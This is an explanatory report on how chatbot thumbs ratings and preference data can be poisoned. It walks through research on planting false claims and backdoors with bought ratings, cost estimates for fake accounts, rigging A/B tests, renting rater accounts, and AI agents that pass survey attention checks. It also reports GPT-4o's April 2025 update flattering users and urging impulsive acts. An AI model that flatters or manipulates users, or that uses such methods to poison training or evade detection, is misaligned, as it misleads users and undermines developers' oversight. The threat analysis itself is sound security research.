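Thumbs ratings can change a model itself, while leaderboard votes change how people see it. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users, and named thumbs ratings as one likely cause, although there is no sign that anyone had bought them. In experiments on small models, 100 to 200 false ratings were enough to make a model pick a false statement in many multiple-choice tests. Getting a model to write false facts in its own words took thousands of false ratings and still failed most of the time.

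### How flattery got into ChatGPT

By spring 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The changes in the April version included a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, fresher data and changes to memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The invented numbers below show how that can happen. Each answer gets a score from each signal, and the total depends on the signals' weights.

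| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Training makes candid answers more likely with the first pair of weights and flattering answers more likely with the second, even though no user has changed their mind.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which no launch test measured. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because users approved of it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that those ratings reward.

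The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that, as well as flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

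This case is good evidence that thumbs ratings can help steer a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings did alone, because OpenAI blames a combination of changes and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It is also little help in estimating how many false ratings an attacker would need. These ratings came from ordinary users, and OpenAI chose to give them more weight, which an attacker can't do by adding ratings.

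OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This should help catch a personality change that shows up in thousands of conversations. It would be less likely to catch one false claim about one product, because the launch tests would have to include a question about that product.

Some attackers would also be rewarding the same behaviour as honest users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched thumbs-rated conversations with the Claude chatbot for ones that could undermine a user's own judgement or control. Users rated these conversations favourably, although each rating covered a whole conversation and the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user in real chat logs who praised a chatbot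 for responding to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Training on that praise would teach the model to give in to jailbreaks more often.

### What one user can teach a model

Users can only approve or disapprove of what the model writes, so a thumbs rating seems like a weak tool for spreading a particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether a user with no other access could still plant a false claim.

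The simulated attacker writes prompts that lead the model to produce a false statement some of the time and an accurate one the rest of the time, then gives the false statement a thumbs up and the accurate one a thumbs down. The attacker needs both responses because there would be nothing to reward if the model never wrote the false statement, and a reward would change little if it always did. The attack succeeds if the developer trains on these ratings and the model later favours the false statement in conversations with other people, whose prompts don't steer it towards that statement.

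The researchers first tested how often models produced the false statement when given such prompts. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, did so 47% and 68% of the time, respectively. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 did so in 43% of 150 responses. The GPT-5 result shows only that a user can lead a commercial model to write the statement. The researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so they don't know whether it would have learned from them.

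They trained the two small models mostly with a method called KTO, which uses single responses marked as good or bad, much like thumbs ratings. KTO makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 rated training examples were poisoned, meaning that they contained the attacker's harmful ratings. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for ordinary users' ratings.

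For comparison, the team also put false statements directly into the training data, which an insider could do but an ordinary user could not. Zephyr-7B then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed the false statements.

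The attack with ratings alone had less effect. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. All the rows except the last are for 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

| False content | Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| Fake financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | Not given | 53% |
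| Insecure code | Open-ended | Not given | 60% |
| False facts, with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 | Open-ended | Not given | 16% |

The questions about the animal had two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. At a rate of 51%, the ratings had moved the model from nearly always rejecting the claim to accepting it about half the time. The rate for fake news is higher, but Zephyr-7B was already choosing the fake headlines a third of the time before the ratings.

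The multiple-choice result for code is hard to interpret. If there were two options, 53% is close to guessing, and the researchers do not say how often the model chose the insecure version before the attack. The open-ended result matters more because it measures what a programmer would get. In 60% of its answers, the model turned off a security check that helps stop outsiders from intercepting data. But without a figure from before the attack, it is unclear how much of that 60% the ratings caused.

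### Why picking a falsehood is easier than writing it

The false facts mostly disappeared when the team asked open-ended questions. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with up to 40% poisoned. Even with 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000, Zephyr-7B reverted to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false content in 16% of its answers. People chatting with a model ask open-ended questions far more often than multiple-choice ones, so these figures are the better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

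Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to teach because the model could already write it, so the ratings only had to make one existing behavior more common than another. For an invented animal, the ratings had to replace the model's existing belief with a new one.

The training method also makes a difference. The team repeated the made-up animal test with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. The false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers, and the multiple-choice figure was 11%, compared with 51% or 65% with KTO. The effect looks weaker than KTO's, although the team describes the two as comparable.

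*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) helps explain how a model can learn to prefer a response without usually writing it. The researchers trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The attack succeeded in only 30% of tests on Pythia and 7% on Qwen, yet both models had learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. After training, Pythia gave the poisoned response a higher probability than the alternative for 98.7% of prompts, up from 6.5% before training. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

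A model can learn to prefer a false response without becoming likely to write it, because DPO only rewards making one response more likely than another. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing the false response in a training pair and a one in a million chance of writing the accurate one. It has learned the attacker's preference, but it will nearly always write something else. A multiple-choice test allows only the listed answers, so it can make the model seem to believe the false one.

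### Earlier attacks on preference data

Researchers had been poisoning preference data for two years before *LLM Hypnosis*, but they usually gave the attacker more control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest paid rater trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret word. They added the word to some of the prompts in a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and marked the more harmful response to those prompts as the better one.

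Changing 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. The reward model is the smaller model that learns to predict people's ratings. The backdoor did not reliably affect the chatbot until the attacker had mislabelled about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. Fewer were enough when the attacker stuck to one topic or the models trained for longer.

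The attacker has less control in the second stage of training, when the chatbot writes new responses and the reward model scores them. If the chatbot rarely writes anything harmful, even a badly broken reward model has little harmful text to reward. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts at this stage, which a company might not do.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack meant to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without using a secret word. The attacker wrote the responses as well as the ratings. The researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to a set of about 44,000, and 3,500 to a set of 349,000 based on Reddit votes. The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment.

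Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 tests with praise, the model worked it into at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question, so people would soon notice the attack. The researchers also found that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the chatbot already mentioned the subject in the desired way in more than about 5% of its answers. This limit applies to someone giving thumbs ratings, because they can't write the responses. It would therefore be easier to make a chatbot praise a famous drink more often than to make it mention an unknown one.

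DPO skips the reward model, which seems to make a backdoor easier to plant. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, poisoned the 0.5% of comparisons that had the most influence on training. The model's responses scored 3.42 on a five-point scale of harm, compared with 3.43 when 4% of comparisons were poisoned at random. To find the most influential comparisons, however, the attacker needs a copy of the model trained on clean data. Attacks without a secret word needed far more poisoned data, and poisoning a carefully chosen 25% had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

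*SAFER* (2025) confirmed that inside knowledge makes poisoning more precise. It used information from inside a reward model to choose which 0.5% to 5% of labels to reverse. This made the model worse at scoring safety but mostly preserved its scoring of ordinary chat. An outsider who buys accounts would not have that information.

A more recent study, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that preference training with a reward model can resist poisoning quite well. It tested preference training together with the stage before it, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Poisoning 2% of the preferences alone gave the attacker complete success on one small model trained with DPO, while poisoning 5% achieved almost nothing when training used a reward model.

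The attack on the reward model did work when the attacker had also poisoned some of the supervised fine-tuning examples. Poisoning only those examples also failed, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. An attacker using thumbs ratings could normally poison only the preference data. But if a developer also used highly rated conversations as fine-tuning examples, the same attacker could poison both.

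| Study | Training method | False preferences or ratings | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | 212 | 0.5% | Reward model fails, but the backdoor does not reliably reach the chatbot |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | About 2,100 | 5% | Backdoor reaches the chatbot |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model | About 2,100 | 5% | Almost no effect |
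| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | About 850 | 2% | 100% success on one small model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | About 212, specially chosen | 0.5% | As harmful as 4% chosen at random |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | 200 | 10% | False claim chosen in 51% or 65% of questions |

The counts for Sanderson and colleagues assume that they used the whole public dataset. Their results with 5% poisoned data and a reward model are the opposite of Rando and Tramèr's. Rando and Tramèr also left poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning, and Sanderson and colleagues' attack worked when they did the same. However, Rando and Tramèr write that their attack also works without poisoned fine-tuning data, and the two teams used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

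### Does the number of false ratings matter, or their share?

If an attacker needs a fixed share of the ratings, a popular chatbot is well protected. An attacker who needs 200 false ratings out of 2,000 would need 100,000 out of a million. If the attacker needs a fixed number, 200 would still be enough, however many honest ratings there were.

The best-known evidence that poisoning a model takes a fixed number of samples comes from the text used in the first stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models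 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They also reproduced the pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, but they did not test preference data.

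Theoretical work on preference data suggests the opposite. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. That number depends on the size of the existing dataset and grows in proportion to it, according to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

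Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who reverses existing ratings instead of adding new ones. They used a simplified version of DPO in which every reversed rating pushes the model by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To succeed, these pushes have to cancel the push that the honest data exerts against the attacker's goal. This gives a minimum:

ratings to reverse ≥ push of the honest data / (2 × β)

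β is a training setting that controls how strongly each rating counts. If β is 0.1, each reversed rating contributes at most 0.2, so the attacker has to reverse at least 200 ratings to offset a push of 40.

The formula may also explain why the two groups of researchers disagree. The push of the honest data is a sum over all the ratings, so if the dataset doubles and the new raters contradict the attacker as much as the old ones did, the push rises to about 80 and the minimum to 400. In that case, the attacker needs a fixed share of the ratings. But ratings on unrelated subjects add almost nothing to the push, so a million of them would barely change the minimum.

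Souly and colleagues tested a phrase that rarely appears in ordinary text, so the models learned nothing different about it from the clean data. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, which much of the honest data could counteract. Planting a false claim about an obscure company is closer to what Souly and colleagues tested, while making a chatbot more flattering, or more hostile to a politician whom thousands of users ask about, is closer to the attack Nika and colleagues consider.

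Evidence about general damage to a model fits this distinction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text that models read in their first stage of training and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (share of poisoned data)^a

C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage, and if a were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter. Adding clean data lowers the poisoned share, so it does protect a model against this kind of harm.

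### What happens with feedback data

Hillel and colleagues tested this on ratings at a small scale, using the fake financial news and varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Even when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, Zephyr-7B chose the fake headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before any poisoning. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of false ratings.

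That supports the idea that a fixed number of poisoned ratings is enough for narrow claims, but the test favoured the attacker. The clean ratings came from a general dataset, and the researchers describe them as mostly unrelated to the attacker's goal. On a real service, many people would ask about a stock-market crash, and some would give a thumbs-down to an answer that invented one. The 73% also comes from multiple-choice questions. Most of the other preference experiments varied the poisoned share while keeping the dataset the same size, so they can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of poisoned ratings.

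Adding clean data can even make an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one not used since the 19th century. Previous research had found that training on such names can lead a model to answer other questions as if it were still that century. After training on the 600 examples alone, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples of other users getting current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got old-fashioned answers.

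The extra examples probably help by providing a contrast. If every example involves both Michael and birds, the training can't show which of them goes with the old names. The clean examples rule out birds, which leaves Michael. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A similar test on another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, gave a rate of only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600.

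Clarke and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their result may not hold for thumbs ratings. If it does, a developer could test a suspicious batch of ratings separately, find no effect and wrongly conclude that the batch was safe to mix with the rest.

Adding clean data often hurts the attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data could weaken a different poisoning attack if the developer had enough trusted data. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded slowly when they kept training a model on clean text.

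No single number of poisoned examples works everywhere. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 18 models with 50 or 100 poisoned examples each, using a low learning rate, which limits how far each example can move a model. The attack did not reach a 60% success rate on any of them. At double the learning rate, it reached that rate on 16 of 36 models. An outsider has no way of knowing which learning rate a company uses.

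### From a small model to ChatGPT

Zephyr-7B has about seven billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues could train it in less than an hour on one specialised chip. They generated the attacker's ratings with a program instead of collecting them from a live service, and did not filter the ratings. They told the major AI companies about the attack but did not test it on a commercial system.

Large companies also train on more than ratings. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, nothing in the training penalised a false statement for being false. OpenAI rewards correct answers too, so a made-up headline that fake accounts approved could still lose points for being wrong. How much that helps depends on how heavily OpenAI weights each reward, which it has not published. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can weaken this protection by accident.

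The best public guide to the volume of data is Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which included a million replies. One hundred false ratings would be one in 10,000 of those replies, about a hundredth of the share in the test on fake news. Meta also used the hearts to train a reward model, an approach that was more robust than DPO in the study by Sanderson and colleagues.

However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, perhaps because they learn more from each example. A company that retrains its model every few weeks also gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it, although later clean data might undo some of the damage.

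Many false ratings might never reach the training data. If a company trained on one rating in ten, chosen at random, an attacker would have to submit 1,000 to get about 100 into the training set. If a filter then caught half of the false ratings selected, the attacker would have to submit 2,000 to get the same number through.

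## What would it cost to distort thumbs ratings?

Submitting 200 false thumbs ratings, the number that changed a small model's multiple-choice answers, would cost an attacker about $13. If the developer trained on only one rating in a hundred, the attacker would have to submit 20,000, for about $1,260. A broader change in a chatbot's behaviour could take 111,000 ratings, at a cost of about $7,000. These figures cover only the cost of submitting ratings, not the cost of changing a chatbot, because the chance that a submitted rating reaches training is unknown.

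All three estimates use the same price per rating:

cost per rating = labour + price of an account / ratings per account = $0.05 + $0.26 / 20 = $0.063

The labour figure of five cents is what Selvam and colleagues used for ten seconds' work in California. It would also buy a minute of work at $3 an hour, which leaves more time to write a prompt and read the answer. The $0.26 is the price of a US verification code, and 20 ratings per account is a guess. Labour makes up about four-fifths of the total, so the price of an account matters little unless each account is used for only a few ratings.

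### What chatbots ask of a new user

OpenAI generally doesn't require the phone code that these estimates include. People in 13 countries can register with a phone number, according to OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, but it replaces the email address and isn't an extra check. Without the code, and with Google accounts at 7 cents each, the cost per rating would fall from 6.3 cents to about 5.4.

People in supported countries can use ChatGPT without an account, though OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* warns that some will have to log in first, depending on their location or network. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, the 2024 announcement of this feature, says the company may train on what visitors type, with or without an account, unless they turn this off. Neither document mentions thumbs ratings from signed-out visitors, so it is unclear whether they count. If they do, an attacker needs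 no account and pays only for labour.

Claude is harder to join. Every new user has to verify a phone number from a supported country, and Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* rules out internet-based numbers. Each number can verify three accounts. If an attacker needed a real $3 phone plan for each number, each account would cost $1 and each rating 10 cents. Anthropic also asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. It does this for certain capabilities and during routine checks, so an attacker couldn't predict how many accounts would be asked.

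Google sometimes asks people to verify a phone number when they create an account. The market price of about 7 cents is for a finished account, so it already includes the cost of any verification the seller had to complete.

Microsoft has the clearest rule on signed-out users. It does not train on their data in the older version of its Copilot chatbot. However, it launched a replacement in August 2026, and the transparency note by Microsoft (2026) covers only people who sign in, so it is unclear whether Microsoft trains on data from signed-out users of the new version.

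Free users' ratings can count. Anthropic applies the same feedback terms to its free and paid consumer plans, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between free and paying individuals when it describes how it uses thumbs ratings. Neither company discloses whether it gives subscribers' ratings more weight. Business customers' ratings offer less opportunity for distortion. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic may train on their thumbs ratings, but the owner of a company's Claude plan can turn off the rating buttons.

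### How often people rate

A broad attack costs less when there are fewer honest ratings to compete with, and most people rarely give any. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. In nine weeks they sent about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 responses, or 0.6%. Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies.

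The Google figures work out to roughly one rating for every two people, even though the study left out people who hardly used the tool. At that rate, a programmer would take more than six years to give 20 ratings, so an account that gave 20 in a few days would stand out if anyone checked.

Even if users rate only 0.1% to 0.6% of responses, a popular chatbot collects a lot of ratings. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 received just one response a week, those rates would produce 500,000 to 3 million ratings a week. The true number could be well outside that range, since people may rate ChatGPT more or less often than they rate a coding tool or give hearts.

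The best published count of thumbs ratings for a large chatbot comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 563,612 ratings of Claude's responses from about 14 months to November 2025. Roughly 80% were positive. The count is a minimum, and Anthropic probably holds many more ratings, because the sample includes almost exactly 42,857 from each full month, which looks like a quota.

Developers may train on far fewer ratings than they collect. Han and colleagues at Meta used 100,000 hearts, which would have taken about 100 million replies to gather at the usual rate. The estimates below assume one million honest ratings, which is ten times as many as Meta used, though ChatGPT may collect that many in less than a week.

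### Planting one false claim

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to accept a false claim about an obscure company, and suppose only the number of false ratings matters. The attacker needs ten accounts, which cost $2.60, and $10 of labour to submit 200 ratings.

If the developer trains on a random 1% of ratings, only about two of those 200 will be in the sample. To get 200 into the sample on average, the attacker has to submit about 20,000 ratings from 1,000 accounts. The sample would still contain fewer than 200 about half the time. A 95% chance of getting at least 200 would take about 22,400 ratings, which would cost $1,410.

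Assuming that 200 ratings are enough favours the attacker, because in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues that number mostly affected multiple-choice answers. It took 5,000 ratings to have a modest effect on open-ended answers about false facts, and submitting that many would cost $315. If only 1% of ratings were sampled, the attacker would need to submit 500,000, which would cost $31,500. But the 5,000 ratings made up half of the training data, and they might have less effect in a larger set.

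### Shifting behaviour on many subjects

For a broad change, such as making a chatbot more flattering or more hostile to a well-known politician, the share of false ratings probably matters more than their number. To reach a given share, an attacker needs:

bought ratings = honest ratings × share / (1 − share)

An attacker would need to add about 111,000 ratings (1,000,000 × 0.1 / 0.9) alongside one million honest ratings to make up 10% of the total. These would take about 5,600 accounts and cost about $7,000. A 5% share would cost $3,300 and a 20% share $15,750.

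Random sampling doesn't protect against this because it reduces honest and bought ratings by the same proportion. A 1% sample would contain about 10,000 honest ratings and 1,100 bought ones, so bought ratings would still make up about a tenth of the total.

The 10% is an assumption borrowed from experiments on small models. No published experiment shows what share would noticeably change a large commercial chatbot.

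The size of the honest pool is also debatable, because ratings on unrelated subjects may do little to offset the bought ones. If only 1% of the honest ratings concerned the politician, the attacker would need a tenth of that much smaller pool, or about 1,100 bought ratings, which would cost $70. The $7,000 estimate applies when nearly all honest ratings are relevant to the attacker's change, such as a change to the chatbot's general tone.

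A thumbs-down can also shift the approval rate more than a thumbs-up. If 80% of the million honest ratings were positive, as in the Claude sample, adding 111,000 bought thumbs-up would raise the approval rate to 82%, while adding the same number of thumbs-down would lower it to 72%.

### How the estimates change

The table changes one assumption at a time. The middle two columns are for the narrow false claim, with 200 ratings in the training data.

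| Assumption | Narrow claim, all ratings used | Narrow claim, 1% used | Broad shift, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $13 | $1,260 | $7,000 |
| Software submits the ratings, with no labour cost | $3 | $260 | $1,400 |
| Ratings need no account | $10 | $1,000 | $5,600 |
| Each account costs $1 | $20 | $2,000 | $11,100 |
| Each account gives only one rating | $62 | $6,200 | $34,400 |
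| Each rating takes two minutes at California's minimum wage | $115 | $11,500 | $64,000 |
| Each account needs a $20 subscription | $210 | $21,000 | $117,000 |
| A filter catches half of the bought ratings | $25 | $2,500 | $14,000 |
| A filter catches 90% of the bought ratings | $126 | $12,600 | $70,000 |
| The honest pool is ten times larger | $13 | $1,260 or $12,600 | $70,000 |

The last row has two prices for the narrow claim because a larger pool raises the cost only if the training set doesn't grow with it. With a pool of a million ratings, a developer that samples 1% uses 10,000. If the pool grew to ten million and the developer still used 10,000, that would be only 0.1%, and the attacker would have to submit ten times as many ratings. If the developer kept using 1%, the cost would stay at $1,260.

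Unlike random sampling, filters help against a broad shift because they remove bought ratings more often than honest ones. The figures in the table are for a filter that never discards an honest rating. A filter that also discarded 10% of the honest ratings would make the attack about 10% cheaper than the table shows.

The subscription row overstates the protection against a broad shift, because counting only subscribers' ratings would also reduce the number of honest ratings. If subscribers gave a tenth of the million honest ratings, the attacker would need to buy about 11,100 ratings to reach a 10% share. That would cost about $11,700 in total, less than twice the original estimate.

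Several changes together have a much larger effect because they multiply. Suppose each rating takes two minutes at California's minimum wage, each $1 account gives only one rating, and a filter catches 90% of the ratings. The narrow claim would then cost about $3,100 without sampling, and the broad shift about $1.7 million.

### Swinging an A/B test

An attacker could also target the A/B test that a developer runs before releasing a model, since the versions may differ by only a few ratings. In Meta's test, a gap of about 97 hearts per million prompts was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 7 to 187).

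Buying 97 hearts would cost about $6, but in a test of two versions, random assignment would send about half of the bought accounts to each version. Their ratings wouldn't cancel out exactly, and reusing accounts increases the imbalance. If 1,000 hearts come from 50 accounts, each account adds 20 to one version or the other, and the two totals would typically differ by around 140 hearts. With 1,000 separate accounts, they would typically differ by around 32.

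Han and colleagues calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. With that method, 1,000 hearts from 50 accounts would make two equally good versions look significantly different nearly half the time, instead of the usual 5%. An attacker could spoil a test of this size for about $63. But either version would be equally likely to win, so the attack wouldn't help someone who wanted a particular one released.

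A buyer who could tell the versions apart would do much better by giving hearts only from accounts that got the preferred version. The buyer would need about ten accounts to expect five with that version, and those five could give 97 hearts. The ratings and accounts would cost about $7.

Telling the two versions apart would probably cost more than the ratings. Two versions of one model are likely to be more alike than models from rival companies, and average reply length differed by no more than 2% between Meta's original version and the two trained on hearts. Even in the version with the most weight on hearts, "bye" would appear in only about six of 200 replies, compared with one or two from the original. Collecting 200 replies from each of ten accounts would cost $100 at five cents a reply. The attacker would also need to know that a test was under way and what difference to look for.

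An attacker who often guessed the wrong version would waste most of the ratings. If the attacker guessed correctly only 60% of the time, 40 of every 100 hearts would go to the wrong version and cancel out 40 of the 60 that went to the right one, leaving a net gain of 20.

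## Can paid raters and popularity counts be bought too?

Sellers ask $25 to $150 for an account that lets its user work as a paid AI rater. Paid ratings are harder to corrupt than thumbs ratings, because companies check raters' ID documents and the quality of their work. But a buyer who gets past the checks can earn back the price of the account in wages. Stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, cost between 10 cents and $2 each.

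### How companies hire and check raters

AI developers often hire raters through outside platforms. Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Nieman Lab reports that Outlier pays by the hour for tasks such as labelling data, drafting test prompts and grading the accuracy of responses. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one rater describes comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, much as arena voters do.

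Signing up is mostly automated. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a worker enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, supplies ID and tax details and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Outlier also collects a video of the worker's face. While people work, up to 19 trackers record details such as keystrokes and mouse movements, according to complaints the privacy group noyb filed in four European countries in October 2026. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says contributors agree to its practices. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

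Labelling companies also check the work itself. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes qualification exams, training and performance monitoring.

Survey platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) also pay people for their judgements, and researchers have measured fraud there in more detail than on Outlier. Most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, though Prolific advertises its participants as "ID-checked".

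### Rented and sold accounts

Pay for labelling ranges from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States, so a worker in a poorer country can earn far more by using an account registered in a richer one. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people on Facebook trading accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. The reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya responded, and one said a Canadian owner already paid 50%.

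Some people run many accounts. One of the six, who claimed to manage a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts. A trader in a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day, but the reporters could not confirm this.

The prices are just as uncertain. One person offered an Indian account for $25. Another asked for $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then asked for $30 more, and then another $50. The reporters paid the first $100 and never received the account.

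If the account had been real, it would have earned back that $100 in about three hours. The buyer could then have paid a worker half the wages and kept $17.50 an hour. An attacker could in principle profit from corrupting paid ratings, as long as the company paid the wages before it noticed.

Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups have offered real and fake AI training accounts, and that about 40 of the groups have been removed. A similar trade exists in MTurk worker IDs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The researcher it quotes found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

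Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it deactivates suspicious accounts. But a check at registration doesn't show who uses the account afterwards.

### Answers written by AI

Raters can also pass their work to a chatbot. According to internal documents described by Futurism, "spammers" on Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024 submitted gibberish and chatbot-written text and often still got paid. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That suggests many used AI, although people also copy and paste for other reasons.

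Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether software could complete surveys with no human help. The program answers as a persona with an age, education, income and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers. It sends each question to OpenAI's o4-mini model with about 500 words of general instructions. It can also imitate a person's reading time, mouse movements and typing, including typos.

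The main test used 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. The program answered each one as 300 personas and made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

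Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete. At a typical payment of $1.50, that leaves a profit of about $1.45.

The 99.8% pass rate covers only the program's answers. To save time, Westwood generated them without running the part that types and moves the mouse, so the rate overstates how well the program would do against a site that monitors how its users behave.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. Five tests worked well, and the best used typing patterns. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms, where the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk.

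These shares may include people as well as AI agents, because a person who looks up answers or pastes in text can also fail. Other evidence points to lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

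Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh agent, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, was never caught, but it did not face one of the five tests because evading it would have meant breaking a web browser's terms. This agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to earn $1.

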